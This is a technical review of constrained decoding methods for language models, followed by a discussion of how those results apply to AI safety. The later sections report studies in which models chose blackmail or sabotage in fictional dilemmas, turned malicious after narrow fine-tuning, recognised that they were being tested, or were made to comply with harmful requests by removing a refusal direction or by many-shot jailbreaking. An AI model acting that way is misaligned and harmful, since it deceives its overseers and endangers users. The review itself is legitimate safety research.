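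| State | After "gets" | After "cold" | After any other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: phrase not started | B | A | A |
| B: last word was "gets" | B | C | A |
| C: phrase has appeared (accepting) | C | C | C |

Every state can reach C, so the program never blocks a word. It only stops the model from ending the text too early, and a model that gives higher probability to another subject can keep writing about it until it reaches the length limit.

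Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that even with ordinary blocking, a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches the length limit with an invalid string. They solve this by working backwards from the limit. With no tokens left, only accepting states are safe. With r tokens left, a state is safe if some token leads from it to a state that is safe with r − 1 left. If the limit is six symbols, this rule allows only closing brackets after `([{`, while ordinary blocking would allow a fourth opening bracket.

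Enforcing an automaton or grammar during generation guarantees a valid string, but the string may not read naturally. With a limit of 20 words, for example, the model can write 18 words about anything before the constraint forces it to add "gets cold". Zhang and colleagues show a similar failure in an existing tool that blocks tokens. It had to produce a sentence ending in "in the park", and it attached the phrase to an unrelated, ungrammatical fragment.

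### Why blocking distorts the distribution

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to token a and 0.1 to token b. If it then continues freely, the probability of a valid ending is 0.01 after a and 1 after b. Both tokens can lead to a valid ending, so the program blocks neither.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Correct share | Share under blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
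| a | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 92% | 10% |

The correct share is what rejection sampling would give. That method lets the model write freely and discards every invalid text, which here is about 89% of all texts. Blocking instead picks *a* 90% of the time and then forces the model into endings it would have chosen only 1% of the time.

Let c(prefix) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from a prefix, ends with a valid string. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction as a theorem:

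P(x | prefix, valid) = P(x | prefix) · c(prefix + x) / c(prefix).

Blocking is equivalent to setting every positive c to 1. Calculating c exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of length 20.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the distortion with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-bit string starting with 1. They asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90% of the time without constraints, but 30% of the time when invalid tokens were blocked. With blocking, the model can choose 0 as the first bit without any indication that 00000 is then the only valid string.

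### Learning the chance of a valid ending

Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for sampling from the correct distribution. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with the estimate c = 1 for every prefix that can still become valid, so it draws its first sample the same way blocking does. After each sample, it works back through the string and lowers its estimates to account for the probability of the tokens it blocked.

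For example, suppose a model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step. Blocking produces 00000 half the time, although it is one of 17 equally likely valid strings. After sampling 00000, ASAp computes c(0) as (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The next time, it chooses 0 first with the correct probability, (1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17.

Real grammars are much harder for ASAp. Its estimates converge to the true values, but Park and colleagues found that they sometimes barely improved in 2,000 samples. They tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on small programming problems. On one, 1,588 of the 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under blocking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, 69 were correct, compared with 363 under blocking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to discover each kind of error by sampling it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially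 with length.

Predicting c from information already available in the program that parses the output takes less computation. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar and recorded whether each was valid. They then trained a small model to predict validity from the next token and the parser's state. Multiplying each allowed token's probability by the model's prediction for that token corrects part of the distortion.

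On 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct distribution was 0.165 with blocking, 0.038 with logistic regression, and 0.351 with ASAp, which was limited to 100 samples per grammar. With the logistic regression correction, each output took 2.5 seconds overall, compared with 3.0 for blocking. However, only one of the four database queries combined tables, and on that query plain blocking was closer to the correct distribution than the correction was.

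The divergence covers only valid strings that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples. It leaves out the probability each method gives to valid strings that the model would almost never write, where blocking can do the most damage.

### Ctrl-G: looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

Zhang and colleagues' method, Ctrl-G, replaces the language model with a simpler one for the calculation of c. They train a hidden Markov model (HMM) on text sampled from the language model, then choose each token with probability proportional to

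P_LM(x | prefix) · c_HMM(prefix + x).

The language model still judges which words fit, while the HMM estimates whether the text will meet the constraint.

An HMM makes this calculation manageable because its future depends only on its current hidden state. The automaton's future likewise depends only on its current state. Let R_t(z, s) be the probability that a text of n tokens ends in an accepting state, given that the HMM is in state z and the automaton in state s after t tokens. At the end, R_n(z, s) is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. Earlier values follow from later ones:

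R_t(z, s) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) Σ_x P(x | z′) R_{t+1}(z′, δ(s, x)),

where δ(s, x) is the automaton's next state after token x. The formula considers every possible next hidden state and next token, and looks up the chance of success from there. To get c_HMM for a prefix, Ctrl-G averages R_t(z, s) over the HMM's belief about z, the same kind of belief state that researchers found in transformers trained on hidden Markov sources.

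The earlier two-state source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and emits 0 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. In this example, two symbols remain, the last must be 1, and A and B are equally likely to emit the first. If A emits the first symbol, the chance that the last is 1 is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If B emits it, the chance is 0.74. When the first symbol is 0, A emitted it with probability 0.8, so the chance of a final 1 is 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356. When the first symbol is 1, B emitted it with probability 0.8, and the chance is 0.644. If the language model rates the two symbols equally, Ctrl-G writes 1 first with probability 0.644, while blocking would do so with probability 0.5.

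The amount of computation grows as n·m·H², where m is the number of transitions in the automaton and H is the number of hidden states. Tokens that cause the same transition can share one term, so the computation depends on the number of transitions rather than the number of tokens that cause them. Zhang and colleagues used H = 32,768, for which H² is about a billion. The same HMM works for every new constraint; only the table of R values changes.

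Errors in the HMM affect which valid text Ctrl-G chooses, but the text stays valid because c_HMM is zero whenever the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state. In the example with tokens `a` and `b`, if the HMM estimated the chance of a valid ending after `a` as 0.05 instead of 0.01, Ctrl-G would pick `a` 31% of the time instead of 8%.

Dang and colleagues reduce this error with sequential Monte Carlo, which develops several partial texts at once. It gives a text more weight if the language model assigns it a higher probability than the HMM-guided sampler did, then copies high-weight texts and drops others. With enough texts, the results approach the correct distribution. In tests on function calls, keyword sentences and database queries, HMM guidance needed significantly fewer texts than blocking did.

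### Results with Ctrl-G

On CommonGen, where a sentence must use three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G with GPT-2 Large met the constraint every time. It scored 31.5 BLEU, compared with 29.0 for GeLaTo, an earlier HMM method that handled only keyword constraints.

Zhang and colleagues also applied Ctrl-G to the 7-billion-parameter model TULU2 and compared it with GPT-4 on continuing stories and filling gaps in them. Some tasks required certain phrases, a certain number of words, or both. Human judges, who did not know the constraints, rated quality from 1 to 5. The last column shows the share of texts that met the constraint and scored above 3.

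| Task | System | Average quality | Constraint met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% |
| Continuation | Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% |
| Insertion | GPT-4 | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| Insertion | Ctrl-G | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

The method guarantees the 100%, so the quality scores are more informative. Ctrl-G's continuations were somewhat worse than GPT-4's, but most were still good enough to pass. GPT-4 is far behind today's models, so the comparison is little evidence of how often a current model would meet such constraints from a prompt alone.

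Zhang and colleagues also used a formal constraint to improve reasoning. TULU2 had left out at least one number in each of 293 school mathematics problems. Forcing it to mention every number raised its accuracy on these problems by 3.4 percentage points, but only to 28.3%.

### Nested structure with a pushdown automaton

Ctrl-G quickly needs too much computation as brackets nest more deeply, because a finite automaton for nested brackets needs a state for every possible stack of open brackets. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (Scribner, Vergari and Belle, 2026) extends the method to deterministic pushdown automata, which have a stack as well as a finite set of states and can recognise Dyck languages and many programming languages.

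Their method, PASTA-G, doesn't list every stack. To empty a stack with v on top and W below it, the automaton first has to remove v and then clear W. If r tokens remain, v can take any number u of them, leaving r − u for W:

P(vW empties in r tokens) = Σ_u P(v goes in u tokens) · P(W empties in r − u tokens).

The full version also sums over the states of the automaton and the HMM at the moment v disappears. PASTA-G therefore needs a table only for single stack symbols, and it combines the entries to handle any stack.

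Suppose a source emits opening and closing brackets of one type with equal probability. It closes an open bracket in a single token with probability 1/2. Closing it in exactly three tokens requires one more opening bracket followed by two closing ones, which has probability 1/8. To close two open brackets in exactly four tokens, one must take one token and the other three. Either bracket can be the one that takes three, so the probability is 2 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/8.

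Scribner and colleagues tested PASTA-G on Dyck-1, using randomly generated two-state HMMs and strings of up to 10 symbols. The probabilities it computed matched those computed by listing every string. PASTA-G's table grew linearly with string length, while Ctrl-G's grew exponentially.

That comparison exaggerates the difference for this language. Dyck-1 of bounded length needs only a counter, so an automaton for strings of 10 symbols needs six states to track depths from 0 to 5, plus one for rejected strings. The exponential number of states comes from giving Ctrl-G a state for every string of stack symbols. With two or more bracket types, the number of stacks does grow exponentially.

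Scribner and colleagues did not use PASTA-G to guide a language model. PASTA-G's table stores a value for every pair of hidden states, every stack symbol and every length. With an HMM as large as Ctrl-G's and a text of 100 tokens, the table would hold at least 10¹¹ numbers. Language-model tokens also don't always match the grammar's symbols, which can break the determinism that the method requires.

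Large models still need such guarantees. Scribner and colleagues asked four open models, with 32 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, for a short Dyck-2 string. All four did worse when they had to use less common bracket pairs, such as angle brackets, instead of round and square ones.

### Training a model to work under a grammar

All these corrections add computation during generation. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that simple blocking works better. For each input, the model generates three outputs by sampling and one by beam search, which keeps several promising partial outputs and returns the most probable complete output it finds. The program blocks illegal tokens, so all four outputs are valid.

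A frozen copy of the original model then scores each output with blocking turned off. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input. The reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output, which penalises outputs that lose information. Training, which needs no correct answers, makes an output more likely if its combined reward is higher than the average reward of the other three outputs.

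Scoring without blocking matters because blocking can make an unlikely text look likely. In the example with a and b, the valid texts that start with a have a total probability of 0.9 under blocking but 0.009 in the original model.

Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes on three tasks: translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific abstracts by field, and listing the names in a text. The table shows BLEU for the first task and F1 for the others, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

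| Task | Parameters | Original, greedy | Original, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign labels | 1B | 0.342 | 0.390 | 0.570 |
| Sign labels | 3B | 0.628 | 0.663 | 0.686 |
| Sign labels | 8B | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.754 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.394 |
| Abstracts | 3B | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| Abstracts | 8B | 0.478 | 0.512 | 0.560 |
| Names | 1B | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.578 |
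| Names | 3B | 0.681 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Names | 8B | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.787 |

GrammarRL improved on greedy decoding in all nine cases, by 9.8 points on average. But on names, beam search with the original model did better than GrammarRL at every model size, and by 7 points in the largest model. Tuccio and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

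Both rewards were necessary for reliable gains. With the reverse reward alone, the largest model scored 0.597 on names, well below the original model, but 0.622 on abstracts, its best score on that task.

GrammarRL trains the model to favour outputs that score well on the two rewards, whereas grammar-aligned decoding aims to reproduce the original model's distribution over valid strings. GrammarRL also requires new training for each new grammar, while Ctrl-G needs only a new automaton.

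### Valid form and correct meaning

A constraint guarantees only that the output follows its rules, so a program that satisfies a grammar may still compute the wrong answer. A constraint that is too strict can even make wrong answers more common. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that blocks type errors in TypeScript code. At the lowest temperature setting, Qwen-2.5-32B passed all the tests on 82.3% of problems without the tool and 72.3% with it.

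The tool supports only part of TypeScript. For example, it rejects valid code that calls a function defined later in the file. When the tool rules out the model's most likely solution, the model has to generate unlikely code and often runs out of time or tokens before finishing. In separate experiments that enforced only syntax, a complete set of rules improved correctness by 2.5% in a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% in a 2-billion-parameter one. Incomplete rules reduced correctness by up to 97%.

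Many desirable properties have no complete set of rules. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) argues that style, safety and persona "lack simple logical definitions" because they depend on the meaning of the whole text. An automaton can ensure that a particular insult never appears (a safety property in the software-verification sense), but it can't recognise every insulting sentence.

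TRACE, their method, replaces the automaton with a classifier that gives each token x a weight w(x) between 0 and 1. The score of a text is the product of its weights, and a separate classifier supplies the scores used to fit them. The HMM then predicts the expected score of the rest of the text. If E_t(z) is the expected product of the weights after position t, then E_n(z) = 1 and

E_t(z) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) E_{t+1}(z′) Σ_x P(x | z′) w(x).

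This is Ctrl-G's recurrence with weights in place of the automaton. If every weight is 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability that no forbidden token appears. Weights in between make unwanted text less likely but don't rule it out. Suppose an insult has weight 0.2 and all other tokens have weight 1. If the HMM gives a 50% chance that one insult will follow a certain token, the expected score for that token is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. For a token with a 10% chance, it is 0.92.

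Weng and colleagues tested TRACE with GPT-2 Large on prompts that can lead to toxic text, and scored 25 continuations per prompt with an automatic toxicity classifier. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 25.4% to 2.6%, and a stronger setting reduced it to 1.6%. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, rose from 25.6 to 27.5, so the text became slightly less fluent. Direct preference optimization also reached 2.6%, but its text was less varied.

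With TRACE, fitting the weights for a new property took about ten seconds, and generation took about 1.1 times as long as usual.

The product of weights is a crude measure of meaning because it ignores word order and context. An insulting word gets the same penalty in a sentence that condemns it as in one that uses it to insult someone. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers detect toxicity more accurately than their product of weights. But the recurrence would not work with an arbitrary neural classifier, which would have to be run on every possible continuation in full.

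## What carries over to safety properties in natural language

"Safety property" means different things in program verification and in AI, and results on formal languages are more directly relevant to the first meaning.

### Two meanings of "safety property"

In program verification, a safety property is a condition whose violation always shows in a finite prefix of a run, and nothing that follows can undo it. Suppose an AI agent that has opened a password file must not send an email until the user approves. A three-state automaton can check this. It starts in "clear", moves to "opened" when the agent opens the file, and returns to "clear" when the user approves. If the agent sends an email in the state "opened", the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there.

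A finite automaton cannot check every safety property. The rule that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones is a safety property, because no continuation can repair `())`. Checking it requires an unbounded counter, so the property is not regular unless nesting depth is limited. The rule that every bracket eventually closes is not a safety property, because `(((` can still be completed.

In AI, "safety property" usually means something like harmlessness or honesty, which a program can't always judge from the output alone. "The spare key is under the flowerpot" is harmless to tell a house guest but harmful to tell a burglar. "The bridge is open" is honest if the speaker believes it, but dishonest if the speaker knows that the bridge has closed.

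Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, instead had a language model score replies for harmfulness from 0 to 100. On 200 replies that they also scored by hand, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.6. They consider the model's scores reliable enough for comparing averages.

### Refusal and persona directions

The bracket experiments suggest that a direction from which a property can be read may have little influence on the output. In chat models, some directions clearly do influence it. The best-known early example is the 2024 work on refusal, which subtracted average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction made open chat models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is much stronger evidence of influence than an accurate probe, but the direction controls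 only refusal. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on refusing harmful ones but would be useless.

Later work looked for directions behind harmful behaviour in general. Much of it studies *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, the resulting model suggested robbing a bank.

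They searched for the cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, steered with each one, and kept the ten that changed behaviour most. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of replies were incoherent.

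Autoencoders did better here than in the small grammar models, where clamping features usually changed nothing. Selecting features by testing their effect on the output probably helped. Even so, no single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did produce factual errors.

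Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether one misalignment direction works across training datasets. They computed each fine-tuned model's misalignment direction as a difference of average activations, then compared the directions of models that shared a base model. Some datasets had the same kind of content in another format, such as medical advice written as code.

| Base model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
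|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The directions agreed when the datasets had a similar format and mostly disagreed when they did not. Removing another model's direction could also increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. Removing a random direction would be a useful further control, because removing random subspaces did so much damage in the bracket models.

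These results could be consistent with a shared persona feature. Suppose that training on medical advice shifts activations by (1, 3, 0) and training on insecure code shifts them by (1, 0, 3). The shifts have a cosine of only 0.1, but they share the first component, so steering along it could affect both models. An average difference mixes the components, whereas an autoencoder may separate them. This explanation is an inference, and testing it would require applying both methods to the same models.

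### Steering vectors that push some answers the wrong way

The toy classifier experiments predict that a fixed vector will fail when different inputs need different changes. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found this pattern in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Adding the steering vector made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

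To build a steering vector, Braun took the difference between the activations for the two answers to each question, then averaged the differences. Steering worked best when the differences pointed in similar directions. One measure of this is the average length of the differences divided by the length of their average. This ratio is 1 if they all point the same way and grows as they cancel out. For the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average is (1, 0) and the ratio is 1.41. For (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the average is (0.2, 0) and the ratio is 5.1. In Braun's data, the ratio was about 2 for the sets that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest.

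Rewriting the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun tried seven versions, some with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 with each other but worked about equally well, and datasets that were hard to steer with one version tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that the model represents some behaviours in a way that no single direction can capture. Another possibility is that the signal is weak, because the differences will also point in different directions if most of each one has nothing to do with the behaviour.

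In one of the hard sets, classifiers separated the activations for the two answers almost completely. This resembles the bracket models, in which classifiers could read depth but removing it had no effect. But Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to separate nearly any 1,000 points, however they are labelled. Testing the classifiers on held-out questions, or refitting them with shuffled labels, would show whether the separation reflects a real difference between the answers.

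### Steering as a shift in prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how much steering is needed. They treat the model as if it assigned a probability, or "belief", to a concept such as a certain persona. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, and steering changes its prior probability, the starting point before any evidence. The log odds of behaving like the persona are then

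am + b + γN^(1−α),

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with neither. The constants a, γ and α describe how strongly the model responds. Setting the formula to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N\* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

With a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Steering strength | N\* | Probability with no examples | Probability with 9 examples |
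|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0 | 16 | 2% | 27% |
| 1 | 4 | 12% | 73% |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 adds 10 percentage points with no examples in the prompt and 46 points with nine examples. A small change in steering can therefore have a sudden, large effect if the prompt has already brought the model close to the boundary. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers until the model continues the pattern.

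Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism, and up to 128 examples. They fitted the constants separately for each persona and held out some steering strengths. The predicted probabilities for those strengths correlated with the actual ones at 0.98, and the predicted values of N\* at 0.97. The rule that evidence builds up more slowly than the number of examples had also worked in toy domains, so this mathematical form carried over to a much larger model.

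With two possible answers, anything that adds a constant to the difference between their scores produces the same S-shaped curve, so the fit doesn't show that the model performs Bayesian inference. The safety fine-tuning example with the null token had a similar threshold without any mention of belief. The formula also holds only for moderate steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

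The formula also seems to conflict with Braun's results. If steering adds the same amount to the log odds for every input, it should not push a third of the answers the wrong way. The mismatch probably arises because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many questions. If steering changes the log odds for three questions by 3, 3 and −1.5, the average rises by 1.5 even though one answer moves in the wrong direction. The formula may therefore predict how often a model misbehaves without predicting what the model will do on a particular request.

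### Which alignment training spreads

In the bracket experiments, models trained on strings that fitted two rules could follow either rule on new strings. Safety training has the same problem, because an example of good behaviour can fit both a narrow rule and a general principle.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, Claude's developer. The researchers' tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data.

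| Additional training data | Tokens | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable choices | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last dataset is the least similar to the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on it still matched the best result with far less data, and it gave the best results on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not improve the audit results.

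The datasets differed in how they were prepared as well as in the type of situation. For the advice data, a model also rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, harmful choices rose to 19%. The quality of the reasoning in the answers therefore seems to matter at least as much as how closely the training situations resemble the tests.

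A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. Similarly, in the permutation models, an earlier task determined which algorithm they learned from the same later data.

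Reports differ on how often alignment training generalises. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. Selection may explain part of the difference, because Chen and colleagues report the best of many attempts at problems that benchmarks already measure.

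The effects of harmful fine-tuning also spread unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data. More distant prompts led to less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. They grouped up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the best layer, so distance probably predicts the answer to any single prompt less well. Fine-tuning data written as code caused about half as much misalignment as data with the same content written as advice.

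Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and almost eliminated its malicious answers with just 35 steps of training on either secure code or correct health advice. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. As with the deleted grammar rules, training can stop an output from appearing without reversing everything that led to it.

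### The case for toy tasks

The main advantage of toy tasks is that they have an exact target. Ehrlich and colleagues, for example, used Bayes' rule to calculate the distribution their edits should produce. Nobody can calculate the correct distribution of replies for harmlessness, so a failed edit can be mistaken for a disagreement between judges.

Small models also take little compute to train, so researchers can train many of them, as in the study of 270 bracket models. Anyone who studies one large chat model sees the result of only one training run and can't tell which features would appear again in another. Researchers can also control all of a small model's training data.

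Small models may show effects that disappear with size, as one effect did in Jiang's experiments. But some lessons don't depend on size, such as that an ablation can miss a second copy of a variable. Toy tasks are therefore strongest as evidence that a method of inference can fail. A claim that large models use a particular mechanism needs evidence from large models.

### What toy tasks leave out

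Most formal tasks have a known set of correct answers, whereas reasonable people can disagree about the best reply to a borderline request. Their training data is also narrow, so a direction that appears distinct from other directions in a model trained on a grammar with ten operators may overlap with thousands of others in a chat model.

Another gap is that a bracket model, unlike a large model, has no representation of a user who might lie to it or of the possibility that someone is testing it. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misaligned on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic had also trained this model on dilemmas similar to the tests, which Kutasov and colleagues give as a reason for its low blackmail rate. The two explanations are compatible, since such training could also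 make test scenarios easier to recognise.

Concerns like these have changed research priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems. This is a judgement about where effort is most useful, not evidence that particular toy findings are wrong.

Researchers could add what toy tasks lack. A grammar could include a marker for test strings, and training could reward different behaviour when the marker appears. This would show how a model's behaviour changes once it has detected a test, but not how a large model works out from a realistic email or file that the situation is artificial, which is the harder part of the problem.

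### What a convincing transfer test needs

The natural-language checks in the toy studies, such as the verb-agreement templates, the English–French model and the Llama comparisons, each repeated only some of the original measurements. A stronger test would fix a prediction in advance, match the toy experiment's intervention, and measure side effects.

Bigelow and colleagues nearly meet the first requirement, because they predicted results at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. But they fitted the constants to the same model and persona they made predictions for, and measured only the probability of each answer. Wang and colleagues tracked one side effect, incoherence, but their search for features did not start from a numerical prediction.

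The experiment with deleted grammar rules leads to a prediction that can be tested in chat models. According to Luo and colleagues, tripling the learning rate should make a model stop producing the missing content three times sooner and stop recognising it nine times sooner. If both times fell by the same factor in a chat model, the explanation based on random drift would not hold for that model.

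Refusal training differs from the toy experiment because it shows a model harmful requests together with refusals, whereas the deleted rules never appeared in the toy experiment's fine-tuning data. The closest match would be to fine-tune a chat model on conversations that leave out one harmless subject, such as chess, with the same training algorithm and weight decay as the toy experiment. Researchers could then track how often the model brings up chess and how well it can still tell legal moves from illegal ones, which a program can check.

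A second chat model, fine-tuned for just as long on conversations that include chess, would show which other changes come from fine-tuning in general. Both models would need tests of ordinary skills and of how often they refuse harmless requests. It would make sense to repeat the experiment with harmful requests and refusals only after these checks. If the prediction held for chess but failed for refusals, the toy result would apply to forgetting in large models but not to safety training.
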